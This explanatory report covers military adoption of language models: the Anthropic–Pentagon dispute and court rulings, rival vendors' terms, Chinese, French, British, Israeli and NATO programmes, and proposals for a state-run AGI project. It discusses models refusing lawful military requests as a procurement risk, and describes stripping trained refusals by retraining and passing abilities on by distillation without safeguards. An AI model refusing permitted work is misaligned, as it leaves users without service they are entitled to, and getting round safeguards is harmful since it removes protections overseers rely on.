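The wording of the law partly supports each side. Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which supports the majority's reading. But every supplier arranges and controls how its product works, so the majority's definition covers almost all of them. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements described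 different threats.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the full court had reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The full court had apparently not answered by early December. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, though by October it had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the ban broadly. Lin's judgment still blocks the wider bans, so other agencies may use Claude.

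### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the head of a technology company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". If one company may forbid the use of its technology in autonomous weapons, another could forbid its use in operations against a country where it has customers.

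Michael said Anthropic had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits, which nobody would want to do during a missile attack. But Lin read this as an offer to allow exceptions, and saw nothing in the record showing that Anthropic wanted a role in operations beyond its usage policy.

Anthropic replies that a supplier may decline to sell. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. This argument is strong before a contract is signed but weaker once troops depend on the product, because replacing it takes months. A company that withdrew support during a war could cause deaths even if it had the right to withdraw.

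Anthropic argues that current models make too many mistakes to be used in autonomous weapons. If a model wrongly marked one civilian vehicle in a thousand as a target, a drone that passed 5,000 civilian vehicles would mark about five of them, with nobody checking. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail. The department could test that claim, and the objection would no longer hold if a future model did well enough.

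Better models would make the surveillance problem worse. Officials can buy some personal data, such as phone locations, from commercial brokers. A few analysts can't read the movements of a million people, but a model could use that data to build a profile of each person. Amodei argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A promise to obey the law gives little protection against surveillance that the law doesn't cover. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic in court with a brief about these dangers (ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion* (2026)).

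Congress could close the gap for every supplier at once, which a contract can't do. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. Anthropic's limits therefore restricted the government's use of Claude but had little effect on its use of AI overall.

### How OpenAI and Google handled the same demand

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic, and soon published parts of it. The department may use the models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". After criticism, OpenAI added in early March that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

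OpenAI also relied on technical limits. It said its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety systems it operates itself, with cleared OpenAI engineers involved. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival on the day he lost the customer, so his verdict deserves some caution. If OpenAI does run a filter inside a classified cloud, it would have more control after delivery than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The filter would also fit the D.C. Circuit's definition of manipulation at least as well as Anthropic's control did.

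Google has changed its position on military work the most. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter against its work on Maven's drone-video software. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies made to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It dropped that pledge in February 2025. Ten months later GenAI.mil launched with Google's Gemini model, and in May 2026 the company agreed to put its technology on classified networks. Given Hegseth's memo, that agreement presumably allows any lawful use. Google still turned down one project this year, leaving the drone swarm contest after an ethics review, but a company can decline a job more easily than it can limit a general-purpose model the customer already has.

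### One drone under four sets of terms

Suppose the Army wants a drone that flies into a valley, finds any tank of a certain type and destroys it with the crew inside. A general-purpose AI model would analyse the drone's images and choose the target.

| Terms | Operative words | The drone chooses by itself | An operator approves each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | "all lawful uses" | Allowed, if the attack obeys the law of war | Allowed |
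| Anthropic's policy for the department | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| OpenAI's published terms | Forbidden "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Allowed, if the department finds that its rules permit it | Allowed |
| Google's 2018 pledge | Nothing made to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | Forbidden | Forbidden |

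OpenAI's clause sounds similar to Anthropic's but permits much more. It depends on Directive 3000.09, and a commander who chose which type of tank to attack, in which valley and for how long might satisfy that directive without approving each shot.

OpenAI's cloud-only rule may be the firmer limit in practice. This drone couldn't reach the model whenever the enemy jammed its radio link, so the Army would probably use a small vision network on board instead. A general model might then help plan the mission or write the drone's software, and Anthropic's short phrase doesn't make clear whether that counts as autonomous warfare.

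### Refusals as a procurement risk

Safety training that makes a model refuse lawful military requests is now a procurement risk, at least while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands. The ruling allows the defence secretary to exclude a product because of such training if he reasonably finds a significant danger that lesser measures can't address, though it doesn't forbid the training itself. Other companies' models refuse requests too, so a future secretary could make a similar finding about them. For now, those companies have some protection because they accepted the contract term that Anthropic refused.

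Developers have reason to worry about accidental refusals as well as deliberate ones, because the court treated both as evidence that Claude was unreliable. Even rare refusals add up over a long task. If a model refuses 1% of steps at random, it will finish a 20-step task without a refusal only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). A developer that wants defence contracts should measure refusals on realistic military work and give the department the results before delivery.

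The developer could also move some limits from the weights to a separate filter that the department controls. An authorised officer could override the filter, and the software would record who did so and why. That would largely remove the fear that a system might "fail to engage". But the developer would give up the one technical control that still works reliably on a classified network, and would have to trust the department to read the records.

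The "any lawful use" clause doesn't cover unlawful orders, so it doesn't require a developer to remove every refusal. But a model often can't tell which orders are unlawful. A hospital, for example, may lose its legal protection if enemy troops fire from inside and ignore a warning. If the model refuses to discuss a strike on the hospital, it is useless to an officer who knows this, but if it simply complies, it may help to commit a war crime. A developer could instead train the model to state the legal problem, ask for the missing facts and leave the decision to the commander. This training would still shape how the model operates, so it would count as manipulation under the majority's definition, but a secretary would find it much harder to call a legal warning a danger to the mission.

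## How China and other states organise the work

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), rely on companies for language models, much as the Pentagon does. But several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a military laboratory can download a model and modify it without negotiating a usage policy. Smaller powers have fewer choices, because hardly any have a company that builds models near the frontier.

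### Military-civil fusion

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods too. President Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping later made it central to defence policy. Fusion also brings civilian firms and technology into military work. It is meant to give the PLA access to the wider economy and to make the arms makers compete. Officials have used the term less in recent years, but the goals haven't changed.

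The PLA does much of its research in its own institutions. The Academy of Military Science, its leading research body, works on doctrine as well as technology. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) educates officers and engineers and has built some of China's fastest supercomputers. Seven civilian universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defense" also work closely with the armed forces.

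State-owned conglomerates build most of the PLA's equipment. China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) makes radars, command systems and software for drone swarms. China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation makes missiles and drones, and Norinco makes vehicles and weapons for the army. These companies have struggled to develop AI, which is the main reason the PLA turns to private companies.

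Chinese leaders call the goal "intelligentization", meaning the use of AI to collect more data, decide faster and strike more precisely. The PLA also distrusts its own officers' judgement and hopes software will compensate, a motive absent from American strategy papers. A commander who is given a planning program because his superiors doubt his judgement may find it hard to overrule the program, so human review could be a weaker safeguard than it appears.

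### Who wins the contracts

The best public evidence comes from two studies of Chinese military procurement by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The first, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. "AI-related" is a broad category that includes drones, data systems and virtual reality. The number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024 (the study gives the increase as 16%).

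The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that won at least two. The table gives their results. The number of contracts for state-owned companies is an estimate based on the average value and the share of contracts with no published price.

| Supplier | Contracts | Total published value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
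| Companies that report no state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Private companies won the most contracts, but state-owned ones received about 63% of the money. CETC won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned company. iFlytek Digital won 20, the most of any private company. It has close ties to iFlytek, a speech recognition company that helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. Some of the private companies almost certainly have hidden or informal links to the state, since the data are based on what companies reported about themselves.

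McFaul and colleagues also found that all three groups won just over 60% of the contracts they bid for, and took this as a sign that state-owned companies face real competition. The evidence is weak because the comparison covers only organisations that had won at least twice, so a private firm that kept losing to CETC wouldn't appear in it.

The published prices total $535.5 million over two years. By comparison, the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic alone was worth up to $200 million. China surely spends far more on military AI than these notices show, and the largest projects are probably secret.

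### What the PLA asks for

The second study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 public requests for proposals from the same two years, focusing on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to make and detect deepfakes, recover deleted data from phones, and recognise faces behind masks.

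Many of the PLA's requests were for tools to use against American strengths, such as software to find submarines from sonar data and to interfere with satellite signals. The PLA also wanted programs that read news and social media to predict unrest and political tension. At least one request was for several foundation models that would work together on video, speech and text.

Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. This suggests the PLA is buying many cheap prototypes to see what works. Hegseth's strategy memo similarly gave American projects six months to show users a first result. Many of the Chinese requests required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies.

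Requests and awards show what an office wanted and who agreed to supply it, but not whether the product worked or whether any unit used it. Nobody outside CSET can easily check the requests, because the originals are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to them.

### From ChatBIT to DeepSeek

The first Chinese military language model to attract wide attention was ChatBIT, a chatbot based on the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Six researchers, two of them from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, built ChatBIT and described it in a June 2024 paper, which Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on that November.

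According to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, the researchers trained ChatBIT on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. That is one sixteenth of what EdgeRunner AI used for its military model. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Meta called the project unauthorised, but it could do nothing about weights the researchers already had. There is no public evidence that Chinese troops ever used ChatBIT.

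Chinese models have since become good enough to replace Llama. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of military procurement documents from six months of 2025 that called for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That October, Reuters separately saw a dozen tenders that called for DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Private firms won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Jamestown examined.

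American officials accuse DeepSeek itself of helping the PLA. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List DeepSeek* (2025) repeats a State Department official's claim that the company "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official pointed to more than 150 procurement records that mention DeepSeek. Those records are good evidence that the armed forces want DeepSeek's models, but they do little to show that the company helped, since any contractor can download the weights without telling it.

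### Papers that promise too much

A team at Xi'an Technological University reported that its DeepSeek-based program assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. That is 4.8 milliseconds per scenario, far too little time for a large language model to write an analysis of each one. An ordinary simulation program probably did most of the assessment, and the language model may have set up the scenarios or summarised the results.

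Other papers cited by Jamestown seem to be mistaken about the models. One suggests that DeepSeek is small enough to run on a drone. DeepSeek's main models of early 2025, V3 and R1, each have 671 billion weights, which take up about 335 GB even at 4 bits per weight. Only much smaller versions could fit on a drone. Researchers at an artillery academy recommend V3 over R1 for small platforms because they say it is more compact, but the two are the same size. Unless Jamestown has misread their paper, they had probably not tried to install either model.

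More sober assessments come from inside the armed forces. In July 2026, researchers from the People's Armed Police and an engineering university wrote that Chinese military models still lagged well behind foreign ones and were mostly used to answer questions and generate content. Segye Ilbo's *中 연구진 “중국 군사용 AI, 외국에 비해 성능 크게 떨어져”*, which cites the South China Morning Post, also reports that they complained of a shortage of AI specialists and said recruits from industry knew too little about military operations to be useful in the field.

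The following month, state television gave a more impressive picture, reporting that a planning system had helped the air force choose targets, assign weapons and order the attacks of more than 100 tactical units in an exercise. Both accounts could be accurate, because a strike planner doesn't need a language model. Still, state television wants to impress foreign rivals, and researchers who want more money and staff have reason to stress how far behind they are.

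### Learning from American models

Chinese military researchers also use closed American models through distillation. They send a strong model many questions, collect its answers, and train a smaller model to produce similar ones. If the answers include reasoning steps, the smaller model can learn some of those too. The smaller model is weaker than the original outside the subjects it was trained on, but its owner can run it on a closed network.

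In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, most of them collected by Jamestown, and found that the method was widely used. In one paper, members of Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber unit in Beijing, wrote that outside models were unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run inside military networks. Reuters describes the code as sensitive, which would mean that the researchers sent an American company the kind of information the new model was meant to protect.

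Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that monitors social media. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It is concerned that distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, may pass on a dangerous ability without the safeguards around it, because the smaller model learns only from the answers its trainers choose to include.

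### What chip limits and censorship do to design

The United States banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in 2022, but military-linked researchers still cite them. Reuters found 35 patent applications from NUDT and the Seven Sons over two years that mention the A100, compared with 15 that mention Huawei's Ascend chips. The applications don't show when the researchers obtained the chips, and some may predate the ban. At least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips, according to Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight*.

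A senior colonel at NUDT told Reuters that export controls had affected its AI research "to some degree". The controls make small models, distillation and software written for Huawei's chips more attractive, and the Chinese government subsidises work on making models lighter. But some of this would happen without the controls. A 2024 NUDT paper described shrinking an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video after losing its radio link, and American drone makers face the same problem.

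Party control over what models may write also affects their design. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard sets numerical tests for this. A developer needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer.

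The 2023 rules exempt systems that aren't offered to the public, so a military model doesn't have to pass these tests. However, a laboratory that downloads a public model also gets its trained refusals. This is a problem for the PLA because predicting unrest and political tension means discussing many of the subjects that a public chatbot must avoid. Retraining can remove these refusals. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original evaded. A Chinese laboratory could do the same, but an official would have to approve training examples that contradict the party, which may be harder than the engineering.

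### Can Beijing simply command its companies?

American politicians often treat Chinese AI companies as arms of the state, with some justification. A 2017 Chinese law requires every organisation to assist state intelligence work, and the government can punish companies with little risk that a court will stop it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers survive heavy losses. It adds that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models.

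Procurement records suggest that the Chinese state can't get whatever it wants from companies just by issuing orders. The PLA advertises for suppliers, compares bids and pays private firms hundreds of millions of yuan. Some of these firms cheat. One of the largest DeepSeek contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that sells computers based on Huawei chips. The military has banned the same company from procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents.

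These records cover only the open part of the market, so they can't rule out secret orders to a company such as DeepSeek. Such an order could make a company hand over a model it already has, but it couldn't supply chips that the company lacks or engineers who understand naval operations. Orders are also often unnecessary, because the PLA, like anyone else, can use an open-weight model without asking its developer. The House committee cites an unnamed American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under American sanctions, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

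China and the United States therefore differ less in purchasing than in what happens after a disagreement. Hegseth also threatened to compel a supplier, Anthropic, but the company refused in public, sued twice and won once. A Chinese company in the same position would probably give way before outsiders heard about the dispute.

The most important facts are missing from open sources: which models run on the PLA's classified networks, how much computing power the PLA has for them, whether it has trained a large model from scratch, and what commanders do with the models' output.

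### France: a domestic company and a secret computer

France wants to depend on neither the United States nor China for military AI. In 2024 it set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, which had almost 100 engineers by that October. The Ministry of the Armed Forces also ordered a classified supercomputer from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange, for the armed forces and for companies working on secret projects.

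The machine, called Asgard, is at the Mont-Valérien fortress in Suresnes, just outside Paris. It trains and runs models that may not leave a secure site, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard*. The ministry calls it the most powerful classified AI computer in Europe. Asgard gives France control over its secret data, but France still depends on an American company, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, for the hardware.

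France turned to Mistral AI, a Paris company that publishes the weights of many of its models, for language models. AMIAD signed a first memorandum with the company in March 2025. A three-year framework agreement for the whole ministry followed on December 16, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, reports that uses so far include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling a robotic unit called Pendragon.

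Mistral trains the base models, and AMIAD has the staff and chips to adapt them to secret data. The terms of the agreement are secret, so outsiders can't tell who owns an adapted version or whether Mistral kept any limits on its use. The state's investment bank holds shares in Mistral, which gives the state some influence over the company beyond the contract.

This independence means weaker models and a longer wait. KultureGeek's *La France renforce son accord avec Mistral pour l'IA dans les ministères* ranks Mistral's models behind the best American and Chinese ones. Arcadia, France's planned alternative to Maven, is years behind it. Arcadia combines a cloud in French data centres, a shared data platform and applications from several companies. Smaller servers on ships and vehicles will keep working when the enemy jams their links. According to Boursorama's *IA de défense*, the first parts,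 messaging and file sharing, are due in late 2027, and targeting will follow. General Fabien Mandon, the head of the armed forces, argues there that control of data is a question of sovereignty and that Europe needs its own solution.

France is also trying to share the cost and expertise of military AI. In November 2026 it launched a centre in Rennes where allied forces can learn to design, buy and evaluate it. The centre should be operating in 2027, though Clubic's *La France lance un centre international de l’IA de défense à Rennes* (2026) questions how well funded it will be.

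### Britain: research at home, models from abroad

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is part of the Ministry of Defence. It studies military uses of AI, tests systems and pays universities and companies for much of its research. It doesn't appear to have trained a large general-purpose language model. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent company owns the weights of its models.

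Britain's Ministry of Defence buys from American firms and negotiates over where the data are kept. In September 2025 it announced a partnership with Palantir that could be worth up to £750 million to the company over five years. The same month, Google Cloud won a £400 million contract for a secure cloud in which the ministry can run analysis and AI. Buying from these firms gives Britain mature products years before France expects to have Arcadia. But a dispute between the US government and one of them, such as the one over Claude, could disrupt British systems without Britain having any say in it.

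The British government's main independent check on commercial models is the AI Security Institute, a civilian body. It can tell ministers what a new model could help a hacker do, but testing whether the model gives sound advice in a military headquarters is a different task.

### Israel: a model trained on intercepted calls

Israel has the clearest known case of an intelligence agency training a large language model on data from its own surveillance. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military, had built a model for spoken Arabic. The unit trained it on telephone calls and text messages, mostly from Palestinians in the occupied territories. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters couldn't establish whether the unit had started using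 it.

The unit built its own model partly because commercial models had learned mainly from formal written Arabic, while the people it listened to spoke in dialects and slang. It also couldn't send secret intercepts to a public chatbot. Reservists who worked for technology companies in civilian life supplied much of the expertise. An agency with its own model can ask questions about a whole population's conversations instead of searching for particular words. The people who wrote the messages never agreed to this use, and most were presumably not suspected of anything. The model may also produce a false answer that leads to an arrest.

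Unit 8200 still needed a foreign supplier for storage. In August 2025 the same three outlets reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud, mostly in the Netherlands. After a review, Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry in September, because the company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the data out within days of the first report and planned to use Amazon's cloud.

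Microsoft could do this only because the recordings were on its own servers. Even then the effect was limited, because the customer could go to a competitor.

### NATO: an alliance that buys access

NATO has networks to defend but no frontier model of its own. In late 2026 OpenAI announced that the alliance's Communications and Information Agency was using OpenAI's cybersecurity models to review software, investigate suspicious activity and test repairs. The agency has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, which would cost $600,000 at an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens. Token use is high partly because an AI agent rereads the same code and logs many times, so it is a poor measure of how many flaws the agency has found.

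Dylan Browne, the agency's head, said in an OpenAI statement quoted by Yeni Şafak that NATO would study its token use to "optimise costs, evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions". That makes sense while NATO can still change suppliers, but changing will become harder if staff build their procedures around one company's agents.

Buying access also suits an alliance because training a shared model on secret data would require more than 30 governments to agree on which secrets to contribute, and each would worry about what the others' staff could extract from the model. Information about software flaws is easier to share, since every member benefits when someone repairs a program they all use. NATO adopted Palantir's Maven system for operations in 2025, so it depends on American companies there as well.

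OpenAI has made similar arrangements with national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and with the European Union's cyber agency, ENISA. In a review that used several companies' models to look for flaws in 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. That rate excludes any reports not yet assessed. Ukraine's digital ministry uses the same OpenAI service to protect civilian infrastructure, which means trusting a foreign company with knowledge of the country's weak points during a war. Constant Russian cyberattacks on that infrastructure make the risk easier to accept.

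### Dependence, speed and oversight

| State or alliance | Who trains the model | Military data used in training | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Companies, then military laboratories and contractors | Military dialogue, code and images, in published cases | The PLA has copies of open models |
| France | Mistral, with AMIAD able to adapt the models | Not public | Probably both, under secret terms |
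| Britain | Mostly American companies | Not public | Mostly the companies |
| Israel (Unit 8200) | The unit itself, with reservists from industry | Intercepted Arabic calls and messages | The unit |
| NATO (cyber defence) | OpenAI | None known | OpenAI |

Israel's unit and the PLA depend least on a supplier's permission, because they can keep running their models without a company's help. Both still depend on others for hardware. France relies on a single supplier, Mistral, which is friendlier than most. If Mistral fell further behind or a foreign company bought it, AMIAD could keep running the models it had but would need a new source for better ones.

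NATO and Britain can get the newest models soonest, because they only have to sign a contract and secure a network. China's short tenders are also fast, though they mostly produce prototypes. Training or adapting a model takes longer, and the owner has to repeat the work whenever a better base model comes out. A few months' delay could leave a cyber defender's networks open to attackers with a newer model, but it matters much less for translating a dialect, which changes slowly.

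Outside oversight is weakest where the state has the most control over the model. The PLA answers to the party, and nobody outside can audit it. In Israel, a foreign company responded to part of the surveillance after journalists exposed it, but no supplier could have done the same about the Arabic model. The French and British parliaments can question ministers and withhold money, though members rarely see the contracts or test results. NATO's member governments can examine what the agency does. OpenAI can also refuse to serve the agency, but only as long as the alliance rents its models instead of holding the weights.

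## Proposals for a single state-run AI project

Nearly all the governments described so far depend on companies for their best language models. Some American writers and officials think the state should build the most powerful AI itself or take over the companies that do. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

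### The main proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for a single state-run project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected officials to act once, for example, an AI had helped a novice make a biological weapon or they learned how far Chinese spies had infiltrated the companies.

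Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that the forecast makes the danger it describes more likely, presumably because officials who expect a race will prepare to win one. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. By December 2026 the government was intervening in the companies' work far more than in 2024, but it had not merged any of them.

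In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations in importance, according to MeriTalk. The proposed measures were more modest than the name suggests. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, as The Washington Times (2024) reported, and the Pentagon would give the project priority with suppliers. The commission set no budget and offered little public evidence that China was running such a programme.

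The following February, Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners and described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China. That month, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. The White House later compared its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project too, though Genesis leaves the companies independent.

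### Ownership, merger or direction

Full nationalisation would give the state the AI companies' model weights, chips and buildings. Ackerman (2026) argues for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, saying that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and can't be left to "oligarchs". The president probably couldn't nationalise the companies alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress hadn't authorised it. The Constitution would also require the state to compensate the owners, and the state couldn't force the researchers to stay.

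Senator Bernie Sanders proposed partial public ownership of the largest AI companies in June 2026. Under his planned bill, these companies would give half their stock to a public fund. The government would hold voting shares and have as many board seats as the other owners, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. The idea resembles President Trump's stakes in Intel and the mining company MP Materials, but members of both parties disliked it, as Chalfant (2026) reported in *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms*.

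Senator Angus King, quoted in Chalfant's *Debatable* (2026), objected that a government that owns part of a company has a financial reason not to regulate it. This is the most important objection for safety. Senator Tim Kaine worried that other firms would expect to lose defence contracts to a company the state partly owned. That would undercut the Pentagon's effort to keep several suppliers.

In a consortium, companies keep their staff and equipment but work on one programme under the state's terms. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Pentagon's relations with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, an earlier version from the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes that cleared companies do the riskiest research and that disclosure rules cover every AI company under US jurisdiction.

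So far the US government has mostly chosen to direct AI companies while leaving them privately owned. In 2026 it made Anthropic suspend two models, moved to exclude the company from defence work, and threatened to compel it to supply Claude. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group has 120 days to report on AI risks and standards. Under its reported charter, it must also consider whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

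| Form | Who owns the models | Who decides how to develop and use them |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | The state | Officials |
| Partial ownership, as Sanders proposes | Shareholders, with the state holding half | Boards on which the state has half the seats |
| Consortium, as Aschenbrenner expects | Companies or a joint venture | Officials set the aims, and companies do the work |
| Direction, as in 2026 | Companies | Companies, within the limits of orders and contracts |

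In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both government ownership and government control of AI. He observes that people have called for far-reaching political controls in every major technological revolution. This history is a good reason to distrust such calls, although none of those earlier technologies could find weaknesses in classified networks within hours.

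### What a national project could train

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how large a training run the United States could complete by the end of 2027 if it pooled private companies' chips. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year, which would be about $122 billion today. The Apollo programme's peak was about 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at the Apollo rate and calculated the number of operations in a run of 100 days:

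0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10^10) × 2 × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The terms in brackets account for chips getting 30% better per dollar each year. A dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chips buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second at 16 bits, or twice that at 8 bits. The chips reach 40% of their peak speed.

A second estimate starts from Nvidia's sales. If sales kept growing on trend, American companies would own the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, which Berg and Ho say could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 40% of peak speed, as in their first method, the total is about 1.8 × 10^29, which is still close to their headline result of 2 × 10^29.

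| Training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (2025), the largest known | 5 × 10^26 |
| 100 days on the whole of Colossus 2 | 1.0 × 10^28 |
| National project by the end of 2027 | 2 × 10^29 |

A bigger problem is that Berg and Ho's power estimate seems too low. They calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants due in 2027. They appear to have reduced each chip's power to 40% because it runs at 40% of its peak speed, but a chip that spends much of its time waiting for data still draws most of its full power. Without that reduction, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts.

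Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s and uses roughly a gigawatt. At that rate, 27 million would need about 18 gigawatts, which is similar to the previous estimate. The government could spread the training run over several sites. It could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put national defence orders first, to take power from existing plants. Still, electricity would be a much tighter limit than Berg and Ho suggest.

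An Apollo-sized budget also looks less impressive now than when it was proposed. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested more than $244 billion in 2025, though not all of it went to AI. A government that spent $244 billion a year would therefore not outspend the industry.

The government could add the legal power to combine the companies' chips. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, about a year's progress at the usual rate. The cost would be high, because many of those chips now serve customers whose subscriptions help pay for new chips.

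Companies may reach the same scale without a national project. Colossus 2 would need to grow about twentyfold to complete the national project's training run in 100 days. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every seven months, one company could complete the run in that time by mid-2029. A national project that met the 2027 date would be about a year and a half ahead, but that date depended on three years of prior spending, and no such project has begun.

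Berg and Ho acknowledge other reasons to doubt the estimate. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of Nvidia's chips, might both push Washington into a national project and cut off the project's supply of chips. The experiments that come before a huge training run also take time, because developers can't do all of them at once. The estimate is therefore best read as an upper limit on the amount of computing, and it doesn't predict how capable the resulting model would be.

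### Protecting the weights from theft

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the leading American developers as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies inside them or has hacked them. Outsiders can't check this claim, but the companies are obvious targets.

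In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop an amateur, Level 2 a professional hacker working for a few weeks, and Level 3 a criminal gang or a dishonest employee. Level 4 should stop a routine operation by a leading state's hackers, with about 100 people and $10 million. Level 5 should stop such a state's top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion. RAND concluded that companies couldn't reach Level 5 without help from national security agencies.

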